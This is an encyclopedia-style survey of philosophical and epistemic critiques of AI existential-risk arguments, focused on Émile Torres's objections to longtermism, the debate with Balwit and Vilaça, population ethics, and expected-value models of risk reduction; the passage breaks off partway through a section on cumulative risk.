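# Epistemic Critiques of Existential-Risk Arguments about AI, Including Émile Torres's Analysis

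## The existential-risk argument and the objections to it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Philosophers and futurists were writing about it by the start of this century, before the present AI industry took shape, and many researchers and public figures now treat it as a serious danger. Critics answer that the argument relies on values people can reasonably reject, on probabilities nobody can check, and on an ideology that shaped the fears before there was any evidence. The best-known critic of the argument's foundations is Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and historian who once held the views they now attack.

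Reduced to its skeleton, the argument has four steps:

1. People may soon build a superintelligence, an AI that far surpasses humans in nearly all cognitive tasks.
2. That AI may be misaligned, meaning that it has goals or behaviour its makers did not intend or want.
3. A misaligned superintelligence may take control of the world away from people.
4. Losing control in this way would be an existential catastrophe.

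The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as a threat that "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He gave the AI version a single paragraph. In it, someone asks the first superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and the machine turns the whole solar system into a giant computer to find the answer, killing the person who asked. The machine acts without malice, because its programmers have mistakenly made a subgoal its supreme goal. Bostrom added the condition that the machine's intellectual advantage must actually give it the power to do this, and a good deal of later argument concerns that condition.

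He gave no probability for the scenario, but he placed it fourth in a list of possible causes of extinction ordered roughly by likelihood. The first three were the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might be living.

The probability that all four steps happen is the product of each step's probability given the steps before it. If the fourth step is certain and each of the other three has a probability of one in two, the probability of catastrophe is one in eight. If each of those three has a probability of one in ten, it is one in a thousand. These figures are hypothetical, but they show how moderate disagreement about the steps leads to very large disagreement about the conclusion.

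### What the definition takes in

Bostrom's definition covers much more than extinction. He sorted existential disasters into "bangs", in which intelligent life dies out fairly suddenly; "crunches", in which people survive but can never develop into "posthumanity"; "shrieks", in which a posthuman civilisation realises only a narrow band of what is possible and desirable; and "whimpers", in which such a civilisation slowly loses the things we value. If billions of people lived contentedly for a million years but could never become posthuman, that would count as a crunch.

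Torres told the writer R.U. Sirius (2023), in *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, that the original definition of existential risk covered anything that might prevent a posthuman civilisation. That paraphrase is too narrow, because the 2002 definition also covers the annihilation of intelligent life. Torres's historical point is stronger. They said that earlier writers on human extinction focused mainly on the deaths of everyone alive and mentioned lost future progress as a further reason for regret, and that the term "existential risk" reversed this order.

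Even sympathetic philosophers find existential catastrophe hard to define. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, observes that it is not completely clear what the notion amounts to, and asks, among other things, whether to define it by lost potential or by lost expected value. The choice matters even in ordinary cases, such as a war that leaves a few thousand survivors who could in principle rebuild civilisation but almost certainly will not. Their potential is intact, but most of the future's expected value is lost.

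Bostrom defines risk in terms of probability, by which he means the best current subjective estimate. His example is the first atomic bomb, which some people at the time feared might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as a real existential risk of its day because nobody could be sure with the knowledge then available.

An epistemic critique concerns whether a belief is justified by the evidence, which is a separate question from whether the belief is true. The worry that the atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere was reasonable but turned out to be mistaken. Someone who predicts an earthquake because of a dream, and happens to be right, has a true belief but no justification for it. If an epistemic critique of the AI argument succeeds, it shows that people are not entitled to the confidence they express, but it does not show that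 AI is safe.

However, Bostrom's standard is so broad that calling something an existential risk gives little indication of how much effort it deserves. Writing about nuclear war, he said that an existential risk exists if we cannot be sure extinction would not follow. By that test, almost anything nobody has ruled out qualifies, including the simulation shutdown.

### Two routes from possibility to priority

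Most people who want to rank dangers use expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a coastal town can buy either a lifeboat that will certainly save 10 people or a warning system with a one-in-100 chance of saving 5,000. The expected value is 10 lives for the lifeboat and 50 for the warning system. Someone who uses expected value would buy the warning system, even though it will probably save nobody.

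There are two quite different ways to apply the calculation to AI. One counts the roughly 8 billion people alive now. A research or regulatory programme that reduced the chance of AI killing them all by a tenth of a percentage point would save 8 million lives in expectation. Torres told the magazine editor Nathan J. Robinson (2023), in *Why Effective Altruism and “Longtermism” Are Toxic Ideologies*, that about 15,000 children die every day of hunger-related illnesses. The programme would be worth as much as preventing about eighteen months of those deaths, and whether to fund it would depend on what it cost. This calculation requires no unusual moral theory, but its result depends on the probability. If the programme cut the risk by only one part in ten million, it would save 800 lives in expectation, fewer than the number of children who die of these illnesses in an hour and a half.

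The other route counts everyone who might live later. Torres attributes to Bostrom a figure of 10<sup>38</sup> possible people, should humanity spread through the local supercluster of galaxies. Multiplying that by a probability of one in ten million still leaves 10<sup>31</sup> lives. The probability therefore hardly needs to be right, because the stakes outweigh any plausible error in it. But this route requires the moral premise that the non-existence of those people would be a loss on a par with death, and some confidence that present action can affect whether they exist.

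The two calculations have opposite weak points, so people often talk past one another. Objecting to counting unborn people does not affect the first calculation, but that calculation can fail if the probabilities are challenged, which barely weakens the second. Some longtermists avoid relying on tiny probabilities and say that the chance of catastrophe is in the range where people already take precautions, such as wearing a seat belt. If they are right, counting only present lives may be enough to support the argument.

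The future-people route belongs to effective altruism and longtermism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find, by evidence and reasoning, the ways of doing the most good. Its usual starting point is an argument the philosopher Peter Singer made in the early 1970s: anyone would ruin a good suit to pull a drowning child from a pond, and a child dying far away has no weaker claim to help. In the 2000s a group of Oxford philosophers, William MacAskill and Toby Ord among them, began comparing charities by results, and favoured malaria nets and deworming over disaster relief. Longtermism applies the same reasoning to people distant in time. MacAskill defines it as the view that positively influencing the long-term future is *a* key moral priority, while strong longtermism is the view that it is *the* key priority. Torres told Robinson that some effective altruists read a 2003 article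 by Bostrom on how large the future population could be and concluded that anyone trying to help the most people should attend to the far future. Many effective altruists still give to the global poor, and people can fear AI without having heard of either idea.

### Torres's change of mind

Torres, born in 1982, grew up in a fundamentalist evangelical family in Maryland and traces their interest in the end of the world to childhood talk of the Rapture. In the mid-2000s they came across transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to enhance human beings radically, and attacked it in the second paper they published. They later accepted it. They told Sirius that they saw no point in opposing technologies that seemed inevitable, and thought it best to join the transhumanists and help the project go well.

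Torres was an insider for about a decade. They worked as a research assistant to the futurist Ray Kurzweil and wrote for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with technology and existential risk, according to Singularity Weblog's *Émile Torres on Transhumanism, Longtermism and Existential Risks*. Torres's CV also lists a 2017 introductory book on existential risks, a few days that summer at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and four months in 2019 at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In the title of a 2018 book chapter, Torres argued for prioritising the "control problem", the difficulty of keeping a superintelligence under human direction. As late as 2019, Torres gave a conference talk on the case for making the survival of "our lineage" a global priority.

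Two years later, Torres published "Against longtermism" in Aeon, an essay that presented the view as a fringe theory that had become well funded and dangerous. Torres also fell out with the Future of Life Institute, which they say removed their writing from its website. They completed a doctorate at Leibniz University Hannover with a thesis on the history of ideas about human extinction, which became a book, and then took a research post at Case Western Reserve University. They now write mostly for the press, including a July 2026 article in The Nation about the "merge" of people with AI. Their critics accept the outline of this history. *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay in Asterisk hostile to Torres's recent work, describes a longtermist philosopher who became convinced that the ideology was deeply harmful, and says the matter is personal for them. As a former longtermist, Torres knows the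 literature unusually well but may also hold grudges, so their arguments need checking on their merits.

Torres still saw AI as a potential danger after leaving. In 2022, they published an article in the Washington Post on human extinction as a potential side effect of AI. They were more doubtful in the 2023 conversation with Sirius, where they said they saw no obvious path from language models such as ChatGPT to superintelligence, but added that this was not their area of expertise. Torres has mainly objected to people's reasons for caring about extinction and to what those people propose to do about it.

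### Three objections and the evidence for them

The objection from values is to the premise that unborn people count. On the utilitarian view that Torres describes to Robinson, there is no intrinsic difference between the sudden death of a happy person and the failure of a happy person to be born, so extinction is bad mainly because of all the lives that never happen. Torres calls this view highly contentious among philosophers and finds it very implausible. Torres favours an equivalence view, on which extinction is bad only to the extent that the way it happens is bad.

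Philosophical argument could settle such a dispute by working out what a principle implies in clear cases and asking whether anyone can accept the result. Observations of AI systems have no bearing on it. Robinson put to Torres the reply that believers usually give, that a critic who shows the premises lead to a bizarre conclusion has still not said which premise is false. It is fair to ask for that premise, and Torres named the one about non-birth. The objection is also epistemic, because someone who diverts money from the living because of one disputed theory of value is acting as if philosophers had resolved the dispute.

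A second complaint is that the probabilities are guesses. Torres applies it to the far future, telling Robinson that people in the 1950s made laughable predictions about 2023 and that nobody has any idea what the world will be like in a million years. Philosophers call this predicament cluelessness. Torres concludes that it makes sense to work on problems we do understand, such as poverty and climate change. Longtermists answer that extinction is a special case, because we know without any forecasting that an extinct species stays extinct. That shows the effect would last, but not whether a given policy today makes extinction more or less likely, or whether survival would turn out well.

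The same complaint, that the probabilities are guesses, also applies to the nearer question of whether AI will cause a catastrophe in the coming decades, though more kinds of evidence are available there. Theorists can ask whether capable agents with different goals would all tend to seek power, experimenters can look for misaligned behaviour in existing systems, and forecasters have track records. None of this gives a frequency of the kind an insurer would use, because nobody has yet built a superintelligence. But if every estimate of the risk is therefore a guess, that includes estimates that it is negligible.

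The final objection concerns ideology. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven movements, including transhumanism and longtermism, that they believe drive the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with abilities as broad as a human's. In a 2025 article for Truthdig, Torres accused Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent writers on AI risk, of hiding a transhumanist agenda behind talk of safety. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race* (2026) reports that Torres connects the movements to all the leading AI companies, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI.

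Historical records such as early writings, conference programmes, donor lists and founders' stated motives can test claims like these. Altman's remark is decent evidence about why some people set out to build AGI, but it is no evidence about whether what they are building is dangerous. The history counts against the belief in danger only if it works as a genealogical argument, one that casts doubt on a belief by showing where it came from. Such arguments succeed only when the belief's origin has nothing to do with whether it is true. If people believe in a coming AI catastrophe because they inherited an apocalyptic story and fitted machines into it, we have reason to doubt their belief. But if they also gave reasons that an outsider can examine, those reasons have to be judged separately, and it becomes relevant whether researchers with no ties to the movement find them convincing.

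## Torres's philosophical argument about human extinction

Torres laid out the moral case against longtermism in two magazine essays in 2021, accusing longtermists of making the suffering of living people look trivial and of reasoning in a way that could excuse atrocities. A later, fuller philosophical account explains how Torres can reject longtermism and still regard an AI killing everyone as the worst possible catastrophe.

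### Living people and future trillions

In *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (Current Affairs, 2021), Torres asks the reader to imagine two buttons, one that would save a million living people and another that would very slightly raise the probability that 100 trillion future people will come to exist. Torres takes the numbers from the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who calculated that if there will be 10<sup>14</sup> future lives, reducing the near-term risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth as much as saving a million lives. Torres says that anyone who accepts this calculation would have to flip a coin to choose between the buttons.

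The multiplication is correct, since a millionth of a percentage point is one part in 100 million. But the same reduction in risk would save, in expectation, only 80 of the people now alive. Someone who counts only the living would therefore press the first button, which saves a million lives, and would choose the second only if it cut the risk by more than one part in 8,000.

Climate change is Torres's main example of where such calculations lead. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype and two organisations that work on existential risk, had told CNBC that climate change would not be an existential risk without a runaway scenario. Toby Ord had put the chance of an existential catastrophe at one in 1,000 from climate change and one in ten from AI. Torres later tentatively agreed that warming is unlikely to prevent the far future that longtermists hope for, but objects to ranking dangers largely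 by whether they would prevent it. In the Aeon essay *Against longtermism*, Torres wrote that, on the cosmic view, a climate disaster that cut the human population by 75 per cent for two thousand years would be like a 90-year-old man having stubbed his toe when he was two.

A longtermist can consistently think that such a disaster would be dreadful, because a harm can be enormous and still be small compared with something else. But the comparison matters when someone has to divide a fixed sum of money. Greaves and MacAskill wrote that short-run effects "act as little more than tie-breakers" when we evaluate actions. A donor who took that literally would consider flood victims only when choosing between projects that were equally good for the far future.

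Torres writes in Current Affairs that we should care equally about people whenever they exist, even a couple of billion years from now, and that climate change is urgent partly because its effects will last for centuries. But they reject the further idea that we must ensure that vast numbers of people come to exist.

### Balwit's reply and the disputed quotations

Avital Balwit, who then worked under Bostrom at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote a long reply saying that Torres had misdescribed longtermism, often by cutting quotations short. Torres responded almost line by line and accused her of an obvious conflict of interest. That may be a reason to check her claims, but anyone can compare the quotations with their sources.

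In the Aeon essay, Torres quotes Bostrom as writing in 2003 that "priority number one, two, three and four should … be to reduce existential risk", but omits the sentence's opening words, "For standard utilitarians". Balwit is right to object to the omission, which makes a statement about what one moral theory requires read as Bostrom's advice to everybody. Torres replied that they were criticising the view Bostrom had set out, not Bostrom himself, and that Peter Singer had written about "Bostrom's view" in the same way. It is fair to criticise a view that someone has merely set out, but readers need the missing words to know whom the view applies to. *Beyond Existential Risk*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, also presents the priority claim as Bostrom's suggestion, but keeps the restriction to utilitarians.

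Torres could have supported the argument better with another passage by Bostrom on the same subject. In it, Bostrom says that utilitarians are not the only people who should strongly oppose wasting so much potential value, because many other views on which value adds up across people lead to the same conclusion.

Torres also quoted Bostrom's description of a collapse of civilisation from which humanity might recover: "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". Torres left out the next sentence, in which Bostrom says that perhaps we should regard both such a collapse and an existential catastrophe as unimaginably bad. Balwit is right that the omission makes Bostrom sound more callous than he was. Torres answered that the words "unimaginably bad" have virtually no influence on Bostrom's thinking, whereas the concept of existential risk has a great deal. That criticism is reasonable,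 and Torres could have made it without omitting the sentence.

Torres quotes other passages more accurately. Bostrom did write that the worst catastrophes in history are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", and both essays include his concession that such events are tragic for the people immediately affected. Torres added the mention of the Holocaust. Bostrom also wrote that because altruism is scarce, we should not "fritter it away on a plethora of feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy". Torres gives relieving global poverty and animal suffering as examples. Those examples are not in Bostrom's sentence, but Singer read it the same way and called the language harsh.

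The most bitter exchange was about the philosopher Nick Beckstead. In his doctoral thesis, he wrote that saving a life in a rich country seemed to him substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because rich countries innovate more and their workers are more productive. Torres said that longtermism thereby supports white supremacy, using Frances Lee Ansley's definition of the term. Balwit replied that Beckstead was writing about the indirect effects of saving lives and considered the lives themselves equally valuable. She added that other things are not equal, because donations do more good in poor countries, and that Beckstead had given thousands of dollars to global poverty charities while earning about $20,000 a year as a student.

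Torres quoted the phrase "other things being equal", so this was not another missing qualifier. They can also fairly judge a theory by what it implies in principle, whatever its adherents do with their money. But Beckstead's passage is about productivity, and the charge of white supremacy needs a further argument about how wealth and race are related and whether intentions matter. Torres barely sketches that argument in the essay.

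Balwit, too, was wrong when she said that Torres equates declining to call climate change an existential risk with not caring about it at all. Torres had written only that, by longtermist reasoning, "we ought not to worry much" about disasters that pose no direct existential risk.

In *Response to Phil Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’*, a reply to an earlier short book by Torres, Belfield conceded that many of the criticisms of Bostrom "strike true". He maintained that newer statements of longtermism, by Ord, Greaves and MacAskill among others, do not face the same challenges. That is plausible for the tone of the older writing but less convincing for the arithmetic, since the sum behind the two buttons and the remark about tie-breakers both come from Greaves and MacAskill.

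### Whether the stakes could justify anything

In Current Affairs, Torres asks whether any means would be off-limits if the end were a paradise for astronomical numbers of people. Torres relies on a warning by the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who imagined an intelligence chief telling the American president that an unidentified fanatic somewhere in Germany has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. Häggström worried that a president who took Bostrom's reasoning to heart might order a nuclear attack on all of Germany.

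If only people now alive count, the fanatic threatens an expected 8,000 lives, and even someone who thinks only in expected values would find it monstrous to kill more than 80 million Germans to stop him. Adding Greaves and MacAskill's 10<sup>14</sup> future lives raises the expected loss to 100 million, so attacking has a higher expected value than not attacking.

Balwit answered that an autocrat can use almost any ideology as cover, and that longtermists are unusually careful people who have written about this problem. Their organisations publish warnings against doing harm for good ends, and many of them stress moral uncertainty, which should make people wary of extreme acts that only one theory recommends. She added that Häggström supports longtermism and resents Torres's use of his example.

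These are reasons to expect that longtermists will seldom act on such calculations, and Torres acknowledged that some of them favour constraints. But someone who refuses on principle to kill millions of innocent people does not need to compare 80 million with 100 million, and is no longer judging acts by expected value alone. Torres's charge therefore succeeds only against longtermists who recognise no such limits. Singer, himself a utilitarian, credited Torres with pointing out that the longtermist outlook can provide a rationale for doing almost anything.

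An article in the New Statesman extends the charge to AI. It cites Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal in Time magazine that militaries should strike data centres to stop the development of advanced AI, even at the risk of war, and his remark that nearly everyone on Earth should be "allowed to die" if people might still reach the stars. Only the remark about the stars depends on concern for future people. Yudkowsky thinks AI on its present course will kill everyone, and someone who believes that could accept a serious risk of war to save people alive today. Rejecting longtermism would not remove the danger Torres describes, because a person who is certain that 8 billion people will die, and who recognises no limits on how to prevent it, has a similar excuse for extreme measures.

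### What makes extinction bad

Torres considered what would make human extinction bad, if not the loss of trillions of future people, in another essay for Aeon, "The ethics of human extinction", and in their book on the history of the idea. Torres (2025) applied the conclusions to AI in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, a paper in the Canadian Journal of Bioethics.

The paper starts from what Torres calls the consensus view, that human extinction would be bad at least insofar as it caused suffering or involuntary early death. Torres then distinguishes Going Extinct, the process by which people die out, from Being Extinct, the condition that follows, in which there are no more people. The distinction is much like the one between dying and being dead, since someone may dread a painful death without minding the thought of no longer existing.

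Equivalence theorists such as Torres hold that the wrongness of extinction depends only on how it happens (Going Extinct), and treat the resulting state (Being Extinct) as morally irrelevant. They need no special concept of extinction, since ordinary ideas such as suffering and premature death already cover everything wrong with it.

People who hold a further-loss view count Being Extinct as another source of badness. Torres illustrates this with an argument by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war would end human history.

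Pro-extinctionists think that Being Extinct would be better than continuing to exist. David Benatar argues that existence contains pleasure, which is good, and pain, which is bad. In an empty world, the absence of pain is good, while the absence of pleasure is not bad because nobody is deprived of it. He concludes that the empty world is better. Others appeal to how much people actually suffer or to the damage humanity does to other living things. Most pro-extinctionists reject killing as a way to bring about extinction. Torres names one exception, the Gaia Liberation Front, which has urged its sympathisers to release engineered diseases.

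Torres asks the reader to imagine a graph that plots how bad a catastrophe is against the share of humanity it kills. The line rises as more people die. At 100 per cent, it levels off for an equivalence theorist, jumps for a further-loss theorist, and falls for a pro-extinctionist.

The choice between these views affects which dangers deserve the most effort. For an equivalence theorist who measures badness by deaths, a 10% chance of a pandemic that kills half of humanity is as bad as a 5% chance of an AI that kills everyone, whereas for Parfit the AI is far worse. So an equivalence theorist can take extinction very seriously without giving existential risk special priority as a category.

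### An AI that kills and an AI that persuades

Torres applies the three views to several ways a superintelligence might end humanity. In one, the machine attacks with drones or synthetic pathogens while disabling finance, farming and government. In another, it persuades everyone that having children is wrong, and humanity dies out over the next 120 years. Torres considers the persuasion case unlikely, but it shows which aspects of extinction matter under each view.

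| View | An AI kills everyone | People freely stop having children |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Very bad, because of the suffering and the lives cut short | Not bad, if nobody suffers and nobody is coerced |
| Further-loss | Very bad for the same reasons, and worse because of what is lost afterwards | Still very bad, because of what is lost afterwards |
| Pro-extinctionist | Very bad while it happens, in most versions, though the empty world is an improvement | Better than continuing, and for some positively good |

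An equivalence theorist condemns the killing for the same reason anyone condemns a massacre. It would end about 8 billion lives, roughly 200 times the 40 million civilian deaths that Torres gives for the Second World War. Torres adds that the victims might suffer in ways that victims of other disasters do not, because they could not comfort each other by saying that it is not the end of the world. Torres calls this the no-ordinary-catastrophe thesis and says that Mary Shelley dramatises it in her novel *The Last Man*, whose narrator is left alone on an empty Earth.

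Even the gentler case, in which a superintelligence talks people out of having children, might leave the last of them lonely and without care, and an equivalence theorist has to count their misery. Benatar suggests that creating some new people might be justified to make the decline bearable. People persuaded by a superintelligence also may not have chosen freely, though Torres stipulates that the machine uses good philosophical arguments. If it manipulated them instead, an equivalence theorist could object to the manipulation, but still not to the resulting world without people.

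Torres also considers an instant, painless killing. Epicureans held that death cannot harm the person who dies, because that person no longer exists. An equivalence theorist who agrees with them would struggle to say what was wrong with an AI that killed everyone in this way. To condemn it, they would need to accept the more common belief that losing the rest of one's life is a harm even if one never notices.

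People who say they oppose human extinction may also mean different things by "human". Greaves and MacAskill use the word to include both *Homo sapiens* and any descendants with at least comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. If a superintelligence counted as such a descendant, it could kill every person alive without causing "human extinction" in their sense, although they could still call the event a horrible catastrophe. For this reason, Torres suggests that some transhumanists and longtermists are better classed as pro-extinctionists.

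### Whether the unborn lose anything

The equivalence view depends on an answer to a question in population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy concerned with how many people there should be and who they should be. Balwit illustrated the question by imagining that everyone on Earth discovered they were sterile. Many would grieve for the children they had wanted, but she thought it would also be somewhat bad that nobody would be left to hear music or laugh at a joke. Torres disagreed, asking whether anyone mourns for "Jack", who could have been born two decades ago if a particular egg and sperm had met. Torres argued that Jack is not missing anything because he does not exist.

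On the total view, one state of affairs is better than another if and only if it contains more value in total. A new happy life adds to the total, so its absence is a loss. Torres illustrated this with a runaway trolley heading down an empty track. If it stays on that track, five possible people will never be born. Diverting it to a side track would allow them to be born but kill one person. Someone who simply maximises total value would divert the trolley.

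The philosopher Jan Narveson rejected this way of counting. He held that we should make people happy but that creating happy people is morally neutral, and he concluded that nobody has a duty to keep the species going. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reaches a similar conclusion from contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it violates a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. She argues that nobody could reasonably reject a principle allowing extinction if it did no involuntary harm to the interests of people alive now.

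Neutrality about new people, the view that adding someone makes the world neither better nor worse, faces a serious objection that the philosopher John Broome has developed at length. Suppose Jack could have either a fairly good life or an excellent one. If adding him makes the world neither better nor worse, then a world with Jack is exactly as good as the world without him, whichever life he has. The two worlds with Jack must then be equally good, but one is better because Jack is better off in it. Defenders of neutrality can answer that the worlds with and without Jack cannot be ranked, but they then have to explain how anyone should choose between them.

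Another difficulty is that most people who see no duty to create a happy child see a strong reason not to create one whose life would be nothing but pain. Johann Frick explains the difference by comparing creating a person to making a promise. We have a reason to keep the promises we make, but no reason to make promises just so that we can keep them. Likewise, if we create a person, we have a reason to make that life go well, but this gives us no reason to create the person. We do have a reason not to create someone who is bound to be miserable, just as we have a reason not to make a promise we know we will break.

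Frick's account would help Torres with climate change. Energy policy affects who meets whom and when they have children, and so who is born. People who inherit a hotter planet may therefore be unable to complain that another policy would have been better for them, because they would never have existed under it. Anyone who recognises only harms to particular people has trouble explaining why heating the planet is wrong, and Torres acknowledges the problems with such views. Frick's account requires that whoever exists should live well, which gives us duties to later generations but no duty to ensure that there are any. Frick himself, however, thinks that humanity's survival is valuable in its own right, so his account of happy people does not commit him to an equivalence view.

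The total view has problems of its own. Ten billion people with 100 units of wellbeing each have a total of one trillion. Ten trillion people with a fifth of a unit each have two trillion, so the total view ranks their world higher even though their lives are barely worth living. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. When Torres used a similar example, Balwit replied that every theory of population has highly counterintuitive implications, so one strange result cannot refute any of them. This reply is a fair defence of the total view as a theory worth considering, but a poor basis for asking living people to make large sacrifices for possible ones. Torres said that probably most philosophers would disagree with Balwit about the sterile world, but supported this with four examples rather than a count.

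### Losses that do not depend on numbers

Someone can reject the total view and still think that extinction involves a further loss. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler, whom Torres quotes, argues that part of valuing something is wanting it to last. People who value friendship, music or scientific inquiry want these to continue after their own deaths, and extinction would end them all. Hans Jonas argues that humans are the only creatures we know of that can take moral responsibility for their actions, so the moral universe would disappear with them. Neither argument treats unborn people as victims, so pointing out that an unborn person such as Jack does not exist doesn't refute either one.

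An equivalence theorist can reply that people would be distressed to know that everything they loved was ending, and can count that distress as part of Going Extinct. But this reply works only if people know about the ending. A last generation could dwindle peacefully and die old and content, wrongly believing that thriving settlements on another planet will carry on its music and science. Scheffler's argument gives us reason to think that something worth keeping has been lost in this case. A consistent equivalence theorist has to say that nothing bad has happened, which is hard to accept.

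Torres adds to the difficulty by being somewhat sympathetic to pro-extinctionism, and in particular to the thought that ending so much human misery would be an improvement. If the absence of future suffering counts in favour of Being Extinct, then Being Extinct is morally relevant, and Torres needs a reason for not also counting the absence of future joy. They give a partial reason, that suffering counts for more than happiness, but this would only justify giving happiness less weight, not ignoring it.

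Even if these objections succeed, they do not establish longtermism. A further-loss theorist who accepts Torres's graph can hold that the line jumps by a small or large amount when the last person dies. A tiny reduction in risk could outweigh a million living people only if the loss grows with the number of people who might have lived, and neither Scheffler nor Jonas gives a reason to think it does.

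### Vilaça's objections

In *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments* (2026), Murilo Vilaça of the Oswaldo Cruz Foundation objects to Torres's method more than to the three views. He complains that Torres claims to fill a gap in bioethics and philosophy without having reviewed the literature. He reports that Google Scholar searches for "artificial superintelligence" together with "theoretical framework" returned 259 results, or 174 with "ethics" added. These counts are weak evidence, since a paper can contain both phrases without discussing why extinction would be bad. But Vilaça is right that Torres cites very few sources for some sweeping statements about what transhumanists or pro-extinctionists believe, and never explains why these three positions are the main ones.

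Vilaça also objects that Torres asks readers to imagine an all-powerful machine, and may have fallen for what he and Nicholas Agar call a charismatic extinction threat, one so vivid that it draws attention away from less dramatic dangers. Torres had anticipated part of this objection, saying in the paper that they do not endorse the scenario and are quite sceptical of the arguments for it. Asking whether an event would be bad does not require thinking it likely. Vilaça's worry about attention is also close to Torres's own complaint that longtermists neglect climate change.

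Vilaça's complaint about the word "eugenics" has more force. In a footnote, Torres objects to the "digital eugenics" that a paper by Vilaça and Andrea Lavazza "explores", so Vilaça has a personal stake. He replies that he and Lavazza considered only what to do if extinction were imminent and irreversible, and argued that it would then be better to preserve some human value in silicon-based successors than to do nothing. Elsewhere, Torres had defined digital eugenicists as people who want to do away with biology altogether. That definition does not fit the position Vilaça describes, and Torres gives no argument for the label in the footnote.

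### Torres's own position

Torres calls themselves, "with some qualifications, an equivalence theorist", and supports measures to prevent catastrophes, especially those that could lead to extinction, because of the mass suffering and death they would cause. In the notes to the 2025 paper, Torres says they are not a pro-extinctionist but are somewhat sympathetic to all three main arguments for pro-extinctionism. They are also sympathetic to some further-loss views, including one they call humanism, but equivalence views seem to them "the most correct".

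Torres's answer to whether they are a longtermist depends on the definition. In Current Affairs they urged readers to care about the long term without being longtermists. In the rejoinder to Balwit they said they would call themselves a longtermist, though not the kind that could give reasons to bomb Germany. Balwit thought that Torres's concern for the future already made them one. She may be right if longtermism means only that the long-term future is a key moral priority, but she is wrong if it includes a duty to bring vast numbers of happy people into existence.

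In the 2025 paper, Torres does not call for a halt to AGI development or say which preventive measures they have in mind. They came closer in their 2024 paper on TESCREAL with Timnit Gebru, where the two urged researchers to build systems for defined tasks, for which safety protocols are possible, instead of attempting AGI. An equivalence theorist could still support a complete halt if the danger to people now alive outweighed AGI's benefits to them.

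## Mathematical models of the value of reducing risk

The value of making extinction slightly less likely depends on how many people would otherwise live, for how long, and what else might kill them. Longtermists usually estimate it by multiplying an enormous number of future lives by a small change in the probability of extinction. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023; later version in *Ethics*, 2024), the philosopher David Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that future lives count in full, which Torres denies, and that we should maximise expected value. He argues that many of these estimates are still too high by several orders of magnitude.

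### Bostrom's multiplication and its successors

In 2013, Bostrom imagined that humanity never leaves Earth and that a billion people live here at any time for the next billion years. That comes to 10<sup>18</sup> years of life, or 10<sup>16</sup> lives of a hundred years each. He then asked what it would be worth to reduce existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10<sup>−8</sup>:

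10<sup>16</sup> future lives × 10<sup>−8</sup> = 10<sup>8</sup> lives

On Bostrom's assumptions, a change in risk too small for anyone to notice would be worth as much as saving 100 million people. He called these assumptions conservative because they leave out space settlement and conscious software. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney also treat 10<sup>16</sup> as a typical lower-end estimate of the number of future lives.

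Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, compare such benefits with those of bednets, which save a life from malaria for about $4,000. Their estimates of the number of future lives run from 10<sup>14</sup>, if humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species, to 10<sup>36</sup> if people settle the Milky Way and 10<sup>45</sup> if digital minds do. The largest numbers dominate the expected value, although the paper does not claim that the larger futures are likely. Someone who gave people only a 1 in 10,000 chance of settling the galaxy would still have to add 10<sup>32</sup> lives to the expected total, and the probabilities of the smaller futures would hardly matter.

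The estimated value of detecting asteroids depends heavily on how many future people are assumed. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper, spending $1.2 billion to find the remaining asteroids more than 10 kilometres across would reduce the chance of extinction in the next hundred years by one in 300 billion. With 10<sup>24</sup> future people, every $100 would save about 300,000 lives in expectation. With the same cost and risk reduction but the Earthbound figure of 10<sup>14</sup> people, the programme would save about 330 lives in expectation at $3.6 million each, making it about 900 times less cost-effective than bednets.

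Greaves and MacAskill applied the method to AI in an earlier draft. They supposed that $1 billion of well-targeted grants could reduce the probability of an AI catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points, and that a quadrillion people (10<sup>15</sup>) would live if the catastrophe were avoided. A $10,000 donation would then save 100,000 lives in expectation, compared with about three if the money went to the Against Malaria Foundation. The calculation gives no reason to believe the 0.001 figure. But even if that figure were 10,000 times too high, donating to AI safety would still save more lives in expectation, so a donor who accepts the population figure has little reason to check the probability.

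### Risk that returns every century

Thorstad's first correction concerns the difference between period risk, the chance of catastrophe in one period such as a century, and cumulative risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe over many periods. If the risk is r in every century, the cumulative risk over N centuries is 1 − (1 − r)<sup>N</sup>. A risk of 1% per century therefore gives a cumulative risk of 63% over 100 centuries and more than 99.99% over 1,000.

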